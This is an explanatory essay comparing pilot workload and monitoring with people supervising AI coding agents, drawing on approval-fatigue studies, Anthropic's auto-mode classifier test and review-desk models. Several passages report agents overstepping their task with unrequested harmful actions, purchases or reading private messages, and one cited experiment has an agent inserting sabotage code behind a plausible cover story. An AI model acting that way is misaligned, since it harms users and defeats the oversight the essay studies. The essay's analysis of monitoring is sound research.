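The pilot monitoring usually also handles the radio, the data entry and the checklists. When that work builds up, monitoring is easy to drop, because nothing happens immediately if the pilot stops looking. *Enhancing Pilot Monitoring* (2024), from the international federation of pilots' associations (IFALPA), argues that the pilot flying can work at full capacity for a while, with safeguards, but the pilot monitoring must not. In its example, a pilot monitoring gets a request for landing gear and flaps just as a controller orders a change of radio frequency, and then moves the flaps the wrong way.

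The federation makes both pilots responsible for preventing this. It advises them to watch each other's workload, say when they are close to their limit, and postpone tasks or abandon the approach if they need more time. It accepts that better monitoring may lead to more abandoned landings. The advice is sensible, but it is based on pilots' experience and general psychology, and no trial is cited showing that crews who follow it make fewer errors.

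People who share a task must also agree on who will act. In another of the federation's examples, the pilot monitoring announced that the tailwind was too strong and assumed that the pilot flying would decide what to do. The pilot flying did not hear him and expected him to call for the landing to be abandoned.

Checklists protect against forgotten steps. Pilots commonly set up the aircraft from memory, then one reads out each item while the other confirms it. The crew of the Northwest jet that crashed at Detroit in 1987 with its flaps retracted had not run the taxi checklist, which would have prompted them to check the flaps. Even competent crews often depart from procedure. Key Dismukes and Ben Berman observed 60 ordinary airline flights for a 2010 NASA report and recorded 899 deviations, about 15 per flight, including 391 in monitoring and 194 in the use of checklists. Few led to harm,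 but a manager who assumes that crews always follow the written procedure will overestimate how much protection it gives.

### Preparing an approach early

In an invented example, the pilot monitoring has 18 minutes of work to do before landing. Getting the weather and expected runway takes 2 minutes, entering the approach and checking the chart takes 3, calculating the landing distance takes 2, and going through the plan with the pilot flying takes 3. The crew can do these 10 minutes of work in cruise. The other 8 minutes of work, which covers radio calls, flaps, landing gear and the landing checklist, has to wait until the last 20 minutes of the flight.

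The table shows how busy the pilot monitoring is in that final period. A late runway change adds 3 minutes of work.

| Situation | Prepares during descent | Prepares in cruise |
|---|---|---|
| No change of plan | 18 of 20 minutes (90%) | 8 of 20 minutes (40%) |
| Late runway change | 21 of 20 minutes (105%) | 11 of 20 minutes (55%) |
| Late change, then 10 minutes of circling | 21 of 30 minutes (70%) | 11 of 30 minutes (37%) |

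Early preparation does not reduce the total work, and may add some if the crew prepare for the wrong runway, but it leaves enough time to handle the change. It also gives the pilots something relevant to do in cruise, when they might otherwise have too little to think about.

A well-prepared crew discusses the other runway before descending. When the controller assigns it, the pilot monitoring acknowledges and enters the new approach. The pilot flying keeps the autopilot on, sets simple headings and altitudes, and checks the new entries before using them. If the crew is still not ready at a point agreed on in advance, they slow down, ask to circle, or abandon the approach.

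Crews often fail to take that last option. Airlines commonly require the aircraft to be at the right speed, on the right path and ready to land by a set height, often 1,000 feet. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, crews abandon only about 3% of approaches that fail such criteria. Most of the others end in a normal landing, which may teach pilots that they can safely ignore the limit.

### Fourteen pilots alone in a light jet

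A pilot flying alone cannot hand work to a colleague. In a joint NASA and FAA study, *Single-Pilot Workload Management in Entry-Level Jets*, Burian, Pruchnicki and colleagues (2013) observed how 14 pilots managed their workload in a simulator of the Cessna Citation Mustang, a small jet that one person may fly. Eight usually flew their own aircraft and six were professional pilots. Each flew the simulator from New Jersey to an airport near Baltimore, then on to Hot Springs, Virginia.

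The researchers examined four busy periods. After the first take-off, the pilots had to set up the automation to join a course from a radio beacon. In cruise, a controller gave them a new route and an altitude to reach by a certain point. On the second flight, they had to descend quickly to make way for an aircraft with an emergency. Finally, they had to reach another altitude and prepare an approach while relaying messages for a lost pilot who was flying too low for controllers to hear.

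The results cover 13 of the pilots.

| Task | Pilots with no significant problem |
|---|---|
| Join the course after take-off | 7 of 13 |
| Enter the new route and reach the assigned altitude | 5 of 13 |
| Descend quickly | 13 of 13 |
| Reach the second assigned altitude | 9 of 13 |
| Fly the approach to Hot Springs | 7 of 13 |

Most of the problems involved programming the avionics. On the new route, for example, some pilots tried to enter an airway in the order the controller had read it out, but the computer offered that airway only after they had chosen a later point on the route. An unplanned failure of the flight director's guidance also added to the load for eight pilots during the first task.

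Professionals completed 70% of the tasks without a significant problem and owner-pilots 57%, but the difference was not statistically reliable in such a small group. Workload ratings did not show which pilots were having difficulty. On the unweighted NASA-TLX, pilots who had problems with the Hot Springs approach rated it 42.7 on average, and the others rated it 41.0.

Almost all the pilots did some tasks early. This generally worked well, particularly for two who programmed the approach long before they needed it. Pilots who slowed the aircraft to gain time also often succeeded. However, the researchers rarely granted pilots' requests for steering instructions from the controller, so the study cannot show whether slowing down works better than asking for help.

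Pilots who programmed the computer without stopping finished sooner but made as many errors as those who kept switching to other work. Under pressure, many chose a simpler autopilot mode that was quick to set but needed more watching later. Burian and colleagues suggest starting with the simple mode and programming the rest once there is time, though they want this tested first. Most pilots said they followed the order of aviate, navigate, communicate, but some did not in the simulator. The researchers question whether this order still suits highly automated cockpits.

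Pilots also forgot tasks they had meant to do later. The researchers advise a pilot who postpones a task to decide exactly when to do it, and perhaps to leave the unfinished checklist between the throttles as a reminder. A badly timed checklist can contribute to such lapses. Eight pilots landed at Hot Springs with the wrong altimeter setting, so their altimeters would have read about 20 feet too high. They had probably run the descent checklist, which includes the altimeter, when they first started down from cruising altitude, and neither later checklist repeated the item.

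None of the pilots who missed an assigned altitude told the controller. A second pilot might have prompted them, but the study had no two-pilot crews for comparison. The participants were also volunteers flying demanding routes that many of them did not know.

### Crew resource management

A colleague can help only by speaking up and being heard. In December 1978, a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The other crew members knew that fuel was running low but did not make him understand how urgent it was. The jet ran out of fuel and crashed, killing 10 people. The following year, NASA held a workshop on managing cockpit crews, and airlines began to develop what they now call crew resource management, or CRM.

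The FAA defines CRM as the effective use of all available resources, including people, equipment and information. Trainees learn to brief a plan, divide the work, admit when they are overloaded, and question a decision more firmly if a first hint gets no response. They usually practise in a simulator, then discuss how they worked together. US airlines must provide this training.

Good evidence shows that crew resource management training changes attitudes. In 2008 Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 evaluations of the training and found large improvements in attitudes and a medium improvement in knowledge. However, pilots who have just finished the course know which answers the trainers want, and may agree that junior pilots should challenge a captain but never do so themselves.

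The same analysis found large improvements in behaviour, which matters more. Evaluators usually have an observer rate how a crew communicates and shares work in a simulator or on a flight. An observer who knows which crews have had the training may rate them more generously, and crews may behave better because someone is watching.

Evidence that CRM prevents accidents is much weaker. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies in 2001 and could not determine whether the training had made flying safer. Accidents are too rare to test this easily. If an airline averaged one accident every two years and CRM halved that rate, it would expect 5 accidents over 20 years instead of 10. But even if CRM had no effect, the airline would have a 7% chance of 5 or fewer. Aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control would also have changed in that time.

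Individual cases can show how CRM might help. In 1989 a United DC-10 lost all its hydraulic systems, and the crew steered it to Sioux City, Iowa, using engine power. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived. The captain, Al Haynes, credited CRM with helping the crew and an off-duty instructor work together, but we can't know how a crew without CRM training would have done.

### Which flying skills fade

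Bainbridge expected people who monitor automation to lose both their physical skill and their knowledge of the process. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Those whose minds wandered more during automated flight tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

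The study does not rule out a need for hand-flying practice. Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues found in 2010 that airline pilots with more recent hand-flying experience controlled a simulated aircraft better. In the light-jet study, some pilots flew poorly by hand, particularly after the flight director failed. A pilot may keep the basic skill for years and still lack the precision to fly by hand while diagnosing a fault.

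In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when workload is low. Its 2022 circular on flight path management, AC 120-123, goes further and covers manual flying, the use of automation and monitoring as parts of one job. Given Casner's results, pilots should also practice navigating without the map and spotting bad readings. Hand-flying takes more of both pilots' attention, so a quiet day is a better time for it than a busy approach.

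Section 121.423 of Title 14 also requires airlines to train pilots in certain manual skills in a simulator. These include flying without reliable airspeed, as the crew of Air France 447 had to.

### Duty and rest limits

Fatigue lowers a person's capacity, while overload means that demand exceeds it. Suppose a rested pilot has 100 units of attention and an approach demands 70 of them, or 70% of capacity. If fatigue cuts capacity to 60 units, the same approach demands 117% of it. Work that is normally easy can therefore overload a tired pilot, who can also fall asleep when there is almost nothing to do.

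According to EASA's *Fatigue Management* (2026), fatigue affects alertness, decisions, reaction time and situation awareness. A literature review for EASA lists workload, time on task, lack of sleep and the time of day among the causes of fatigue on long flights. Crews can relieve overload in minutes by postponing tasks, but they need sleep to recover from fatigue.

American passenger airlines must give pilots at least 10 hours of rest before duty, including a chance for 8 hours of uninterrupted sleep, according to Fox News' *Hidden danger in cockpit surfaces as 3 in 4 pilots report 'microsleep'*. For a crew of two, the duty limit ranges from 9 hours for starts soon after midnight to 14 hours for some morning starts. European rules set a basic maximum of 13 hours a day, with lower limits for night duty and for duties with several flights. A captain may extend the duty by up to two hours if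 something unforeseen happens. EASA's *Fatigue Risk Management* (2026) describes the agency's February proposal to update the limits for air taxis, medical flights by aeroplane and commercial flights with one pilot.

Controllers also have limits on continuous work. American tower controllers may not normally work more than 10 hours in a row, and the FAA's agreement with their union generally provides a break after two hours on position. Britain's scheme requires at least 30 minutes of break for every two hours of operational duty, but allows up to four hours without a break when traffic is light and intermittent. This allowance makes sense for avoiding exhaustion, but is harder to reconcile with Mackworth's finding that people miss rare signals more often after half an hour. More frequent breaks also have a drawback, because each replacement has to learn the traffic situation before taking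 over.

Duty limits can give people time to sleep but cannot ensure that they do. In January 2024, both pilots of a Batik Air A320 fell asleep on a flight to Jakarta with 153 passengers. The first officer, who had been helping to care for month-old twins, dozed off while the captain was resting. According to The Straits Times' *3 in 4 pilots report dozing off or fighting sleep while flying*, the captain woke about 28 minutes after the first officer's last radio call and found the aircraft off course. It landed safely.

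American rules therefore also require pilots to report when they are unfit, and airlines to take them off duty. But people may not realise how tired they are. In an FAA study from February 2026, *Benchmarking Fatigue in United States Helicopter Air Ambulance Pilots*, 120 pilots took reaction-time tests and rated their own fatigue and sleepiness before, during and after a week of duty. Their performance worsened during the week, but their ratings stayed much the same. A manager who relies only on self-reports would miss that decline.

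### The 2026 survey of European pilots

Pilots may also fly even when they know they are too tired. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions and associations, commissioned the consultancy Baines Simmons to survey pilots about fatigue. Blick's *Plus de 75% des pilotes européens disent se sont déjà endormis* (2026) reports 7,198 respondents from 32 countries. They answered between 4 August and 7 September 2026, during the busy summer season.

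- 76.8% reported at least one "microsleep" in the cockpit during the previous four weeks.
- 52% had flown at least once in the previous three months when they now thought they should have declared themselves unfit.
- 37.2% usually tell their airline when they are unfit through fatigue, but 24.2% keep quiet and work the flight.
- 11.9% trusted their airline's system for reporting fatigue.

The survey question behind the microsleep figure also counted nodding heads and struggling to keep one's eyes open, according to the wording given in Slovenske novice's *Šokantna vseevropska študija* (2026). The figure therefore does not mean that three quarters of the pilots fell asleep. It also does not show how often both pilots were drowsy at once.

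The answers were anonymous, which may have made pilots more candid, but the researchers could not check them against sleep records or flight data. Participation was voluntary, so tired or dissatisfied pilots may have been more likely to respond. The association also campaigns for stronger protection for pilots who report fatigue. Ian Holder, managing director of Baines Simmons, said the results reflect pilots' experiences and do not directly measure safety, according to Antena 3's *Aproape un sfert dintre piloții europeni zboară deși sunt prea obosiți*.

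The association's 2023 survey produced similar figures. ETSC's *Survey raises concerns over commercial pilot fatigue in Europe* (2023) reported that 75% of pilots had experienced a microsleep and 12% trusted the reporting system. However, the mix of respondents had changed by 2026, with the number working for Swiss operators, for example, falling from 771 to 97. The similar figures suggest that the complaints are persistent, but they cannot show precisely whether fatigue has increased or decreased.

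Fear of the consequences may partly explain the silence. According to AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026), 69.1% were at least somewhat worried about what might happen if they refused to extend a duty period. About two in five pilots at airlines based in Spain said they usually fly when too tired, compared with one in ten at airlines based in Britain. Differences in schedules and respondents could account for part of that gap, but regulators still have reason to compare how airlines in the two countries treat pilots who report being unfit.

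## What has been measured when people supervise AI agents

Many software developers now supervise AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a company's payment page. The agent may first present a plan for approval. As it works, it stops to ask permission to run commands, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. When it finishes, it hands over the changed code. The developer has to judge the plan, each command and the finished code, often while doing something else.

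*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that, besides answering these requests, developers set limits before the agent starts, plan with it, watch it work and review the result. They also take shortcuts, such as treating a passed test as proof that the code is correct.

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 experienced developers at their own research organisation, 8 of whom usually had three agents working at once. Developers sometimes found that an agent had stopped to ask a question and had been waiting unnoticed. Agents also write faster than people read. The paper cites figures of about 3,200 words of output for one task and a reading speed of 238 words a minute, so reading everything would take more than 13 minutes per task. A developer with three busy agents can only sample their output, much as a pilot glances from one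 instrument to the next.

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention of a person who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell AI agents, told US standards officials that approval fatigue was a core weakness of approval prompts. Research on alarms makes their concern plausible, but measuring the problem requires counting the dangerous actions that people approve.

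### Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, published such a count in August 2026 in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

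Anthropic also tested the same commands on auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it flags as dangerous. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic's figures for the commands on which the testers and the classifier disagreed are enough to calculate the rest of the comparison.

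| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. If the testers had caught the 116 commands that the classifier missed at the same 13.6% rate, they would have stopped about 16. They stopped 6, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some looked less dangerous than others.

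The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions got longer, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

### What the result says about attention

With so many testers, chance has little effect on the overall result, and the true catch rate under these conditions is probably between about 12% and 16%. It is less clear how closely the conditions resemble ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own to lose and faced no consequences for approving a bad command, so a developer working on a real project has more reason to read each prompt. But people who know someone is evaluating them are usually more careful than normal.

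The decline during sessions is weaker evidence. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Testers who click quickly may reach 50 prompts sooner, and may have been careless from the start. Suppose half the testers are careful and block 29% of dangerous commands, while the other half are hasty and block 5%. Together they block 17%. If only the hasty testers reach 50 prompts, the share blocked at that point is 5%, even though nobody's attention has changed.

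Anthropic did not report how many testers saw the command late, or how the vendor chose when to show it. A stronger experiment would give every tester a session of the same length and show the dangerous command after either 5 or 50 prompts, chosen at random. Apart from chance differences, the two groups would then differ only in how many prompts they had answered before seeing the command.

About 83% of testers who saw the command early in the session approved it, so fatigue does not explain most of the misses, even if it explains the whole decline. These testers may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, assumed that a test environment was harmless, or not understood the command. Anthropic reported no workload ratings that could help separate these explanations from overload.

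A fair comparison between people and the classifier also needs the false-block rate of each, meaning the share of harmless commands it would stop, because a program that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. Anthropic gave no such rate for the experiment, but its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions.

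The same article reports a less favourable miss rate of 17% on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier works in two stages, and its quick first stage missed only 6.6% of these actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Designers of cockpit alerts face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms when they choose a threshold.

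If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 actions include 10 dangerous ones. At the reported rates, the classifier would stop eight or nine of these, along with about 40 harmless actions. People who performed like the testers would stop one or two of the dangerous ones. Wrongly blocking an action usually does little harm, because the agent tries another way, so the classifier would probably still do better than they would. But the 0.4% and the 89% come from separate tests, and Anthropic may have changed the classifier in between.

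Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and published the experiment to support making auto mode the default. An independent replication with developers working on their own projects would be more convincing. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Approval rates in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic suggests that many users approve commands by reflex, though it acknowledges that most commands are probably safe.

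People can review commands carefully and still approve nearly all of them. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects only that one approves 99.9%, while someone who approves every command without reading it approves 100%. At that rate of danger, users who approve 97% must be rejecting some harmless commands, perhaps because they prefer another way of doing the task. Only the approval rate for dangerous commands can distinguish careful users from careless ones.

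The rejection rate for plans shows that users do not accept everything an agent proposes. They may read plans more carefully than commands, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A developer can reject a harmless plan because it solves the wrong problem. A command is often a small step in a plan the developer has already approved.

Users' settings show more directly that many want fewer prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. Turning the checks off can be sensible for a disposable test project but dangerous on a computer that holds customer records.

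Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the experiment with testers, this comparison comes from real work. But users chose their own mode, so those who used auto mode may have had different tasks or been more cautious in other ways. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

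Even a rested, attentive person can approve a harmful command by mistake if the prompt does not show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. Some reports involved both. For example, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but its effect depends on code that the prompt does not show.

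Careful developers can also be inconsistent in what they check. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one kind of action, such as letting the agent use the internet, without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others.

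These answers describe what developers remember doing, and Wu and colleagues did not recruit a representative sample. The survey also cannot show why people approve without looking closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) says repeated approval may reflect "habit, fatigue, or a need to keep moving" rather than growing trust.

### Separating overload from other causes

A log shows that someone approved a dangerous command, but not why. Researchers can look for different evidence of each likely cause.

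| Cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Overload | People miss more when they have more to do at once, and their workload ratings rise |
| Boredom | People miss more as a quiet watch goes on, and improve after a break |
| Habit | People approve equally quickly whatever the prompt says |
| Misplaced trust | People feel sure of work they have barely checked, and check more after a visible failure |

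Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, collected several of these kinds of evidence in one experiment. Their 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each did six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible test in two, and passed the tests but had a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

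Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The researchers had participants fill in NASA-TLX after each task and used a watch to record their heart activity and breathing. Neither the heart nor the breathing measures differed reliably between the defects that participants fixed and those they did not. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results. Growing fatigue would tend to lower that share.

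Misplaced trust fits these results better than overload. Participants had one agent and one task at a time, and many accepted a passed test as enough evidence. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. This suggests that a failure makes people more careful only briefly, although the 11 tasks came from just six people. Lack of skill also played a part. Beginners, who can read every line carefully and still not recognise an error, fixed 17% of the defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57%.

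Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. The longer time includes the repair, so the difference does not show that longer checking finds more defects.

People may also approve an action because they want it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. One group had to approve or deny all 18. For another group, an AI model automatically allowed 8 harmless actions and left the person to decide on the other 10, including all 7 that went beyond the task.

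The people who decided on every action approved 40% of the actions that went too far, and those with only 10 prompts approved 46%. Cutting the prompts by almost half therefore brought no clear benefit, even though 7 of the remaining 10 should have been refused. A third group wrote rules in advance, mostly telling the assistant to ask each time. They approved 67% of the excessive actions it asked about, but their ratings of effort did not differ reliably from those of the other groups.

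Fatigue and boredom are unlikely explanations, because people spent only about two minutes on these decisions. Some participants seem to have found the extra actions useful. In the group that decided on everything, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 35% let the assistant read private messages. Yan's results are therefore not directly comparable with Anthropic's, whose testers approved commands that nobody should have wanted. The assistant was also fictional, so approving a purchase cost participants nothing.

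Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% did not detect harmful code that an agent had inserted as sabotage. Even when a monitoring program displayed a warning, 56% accepted the code. The most common reason was minimal review (67% of cases), followed by a plausible cover story (22%) and trust built up through routine use (11%). Minimal review could itself result from overload, habit or trust, so these figures do not establish the underlying cause.

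Supervising an agent that uses websites may come closer to overload. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examines manipulative web designs, such as hidden terms and default choices that favour the seller. In 14 of 16 tasks, people avoided these tricks more often when they supervised an agent than when they worked alone. But they also noticed fewer of them, answering 66% of the time that they had not seen one, compared with 59% when alone. The interface showed the agent's written plan beside the web page, so people had to divide their attention, and they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen. This fits Wickens's account of tasks that compete for the same visual capacity, though the difference in awareness was small.

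Describing an AI system as an employee may also affect how well people check its work. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), from the business consultancy Boston Consulting Group, summarises the firm's study of more than 1,200 managers. Managers identified 18% fewer errors when the researchers presented the AI as an employee, and they held individual people less responsible and the AI more responsible. If the work to check was otherwise the same, this shift in responsibility explains the result better than overload does.

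### Security alerts

Security analysts review alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's computers, and some now use AI to help sort and investigate them. According to *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026), security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them (about 3,000), and report that 83% are false alarms. The figures come from a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, which sells attack-detection software.

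Analysts might ignore an alert because they distrust it, not only because they are overloaded. Someone who knows that a certain alert usually comes from harmless software may reasonably skip it, but this is a mistake when an attack triggers the same alert. An AI filter that removes most false alarms could reduce both overload and distrust but encourage complacency.

Two studies of AI assistance for security analysts measured usage, speed and accuracy, but not missed attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a review, describes a ten-month study of 45 analysts who sent 3,090 requests to GPT-4, mostly to help them understand what they were looking at. The review also describes Microsoft's trial of its own product, in which 149 novices worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate. The increase in speed does not show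 how heavy the novices found the workload.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a more direct test, in which 40 participants would sort alerts under realistic conditions, with a high volume of alerts and a risk of missing real attacks. The researchers left the experiment for future work.

### The 2026 survey of 1,488 workers

Surveys can reach many more kinds of workers than laboratory experiments can. In March 2026, researchers from BCG and the University of California, Riverside published a survey of 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies. The researchers asked about their use of AI, their experiences at work, and their thinking and emotions, according to Harvard Business Review's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026).

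Workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. According to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), reading and interpreting a language model's text, for example, needs more oversight than letting an agent complete administrative tasks.

The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* reports that 14% of workers who used AI said they had experienced "brain fry", which the study's researchers define as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity. The share ranged from 6% in legal departments to 26% in marketing. Those workers also reported making 39% more major errors, but the researchers did not check their work. People who used AI to replace repetitive tasks, however, had burnout scores 15% lower.

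Workers reported higher productivity with two AI tools than with one, and the highest with three. With more than three, reported productivity fell. The survey was taken at one time and compared different people, so it cannot establish that three tools is "the limit", as The Decoder calls it. The people with four tools may have had more demanding jobs, or managers who kept adding new software, and might have been just as tired with two.

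Workers also judged their own productivity, which is hard to do accurately. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster, although they took 19% longer with the tools. A worker in a bad mood may also report both more overload and lower productivity, even if neither caused the other.

The number of tools a person uses is a poor measure of their supervisory work. One worker might use four tools, including a translation program and a meeting recorder that need almost no attention, while another might use a single tool to run five coding agents. As with drones, the load depends on how many agents there are, how often each one needs help, and for how long.

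To find a limit, researchers would have to have the same people supervise different numbers of agents in random order, plant realistic errors in the agents' work, and record both workload and missed errors. They would also have to repeat the experiment with different kinds of work. BCG advises companies on adopting AI, which is another reason to want independent measurements.

The survey is still useful evidence that many workers find oversight tiring, and the developers in Wu's survey gave similar answers. Although 83% said that agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervisory activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of the developers reported both. Both can be true because an agent can take over hours of routine typing and leave the developer with a shorter but harder job. The activities that most developers found demanding were understanding code they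 had not written, keeping track of changes, and dealing with uncertainty about whether the work was correct.

Better displays can make it easier to run several agents without making their work easier to check. Long and colleagues gave 16 developers short coding tasks, with and without a tool that planned the work, recorded what each agent did and showed which ones needed help. With the tool, the developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate, supervised one more agent on average at their busiest moment, and said that keeping track took less effort. But they did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent that was going wrong.

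## Applying aviation's methods to AI supervision

At a hypothetical company, staff at a review desk approve or refuse requests from AI agents throughout a shift. The agents write and run code, and they might ask to install a package, change a database or publish a new version of a website. The desk receives 120 requests an hour, and a reviewer takes 45 seconds to decide on each one.

### Staffing the desk

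Reviewing 120 requests an hour at 45 seconds each takes 90 minutes of work every hour, enough to keep 1.5 people fully busy. If each reviewer can be busy at most 70% of the time, the desk needs 1.5 ÷ 0.7 = 2.1 people, so the company has to hire three. If requests arrive at random, they would wait an average of 58 seconds with two reviewers and 7 seconds with three.

This calculation carries over directly from air traffic control and drone supervision, but the time needed for a review is harder to measure. An analyst can time a pilot's data entry because the pilot has not finished until the data are in. A reviewer can click "approve" at any moment, so the time spent on a request may be shorter than the time needed to check it. At 238 words a minute, a reviewer can read about 180 words in 45 seconds. That is enough for a command and a short explanation, but not for a long script that the command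 will run.

The staffing depends almost entirely on this figure.

| Time for each review | Reviewers if fully busy | Reviewers at a 70% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 0.5 | 1 |
| 45 seconds | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 minutes | 6 | 9 |
| 10 minutes | 20 | 29 |

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) tried something close to the first row in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. They gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses.

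In aviation's final test of crew size, evaluators compare a new cockpit with one that has a good safety record. AI supervision has no equivalent test yet because no review desk has such a record. A company can still compare two versions of its own desk if it can measure how many dangerous requests each one stops.

### Choosing what to escalate

If a proper check takes three minutes, the company needs either nine reviewers or a smaller number of requests. Cockpit designers reduce alerts by deciding in advance which conditions deserve one. Nobody can list everything an agent might ask to do, so the company can list kinds of consequences instead, such as deleting data, spending money, sending information outside the company or changing a live system.

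Suppose that 90 of the 120 requests only read files or change a test copy that the company can restore. Software allows and logs these. It refuses another 6 that break a fixed rule or that a filter flags as dangerous. The remaining 24 could have serious consequences, so they go to reviewers. At three minutes each, they take 72 minutes an hour, which two people can handle at 60% utilisation. The desk now has one person fewer, and each review can take four times as long.

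Letting people decide on the requests that a filter flags can be less safe than refusing those requests automatically. Suppose the filter flags 9 out of 10 dangerous requests, and reviewers approve half of the dangerous requests they see. Sending the flagged requests to reviewers would stop 4.5 of the 10 on average, while refusing them automatically would stop 9. A refusal should therefore stand unless someone takes deliberate steps to overturn it. Reviewers contribute more by examining serious requests that the filter has passed.

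People may also disagree about which requests are serious. Cockpit designers don't face this problem with an engine fire, which everyone agrees is urgent. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers, who labelled 125 coding-agent actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. However, Turan deliberately chose difficult actions, and simulated reviewers are a poor substitute for people.

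### A model in which more escalation is less safe

Turan used the same 125 actions to ask how many requests a person should see. A language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Software allowed the actions below a chosen score and escalated the rest to a simulated reviewer, who caught every dangerous action at first but grew less reliable after reaching a set capacity. Beyond that point, the chance of catching a dangerous action was:

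reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (requests reviewed − capacity), but never less than 0.2

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th request and only 20% from the 65th onwards. Software that escalates too little lets dangerous actions through without review, but escalating too much wears the reviewer out by the time the dangerous ones arrive.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
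|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

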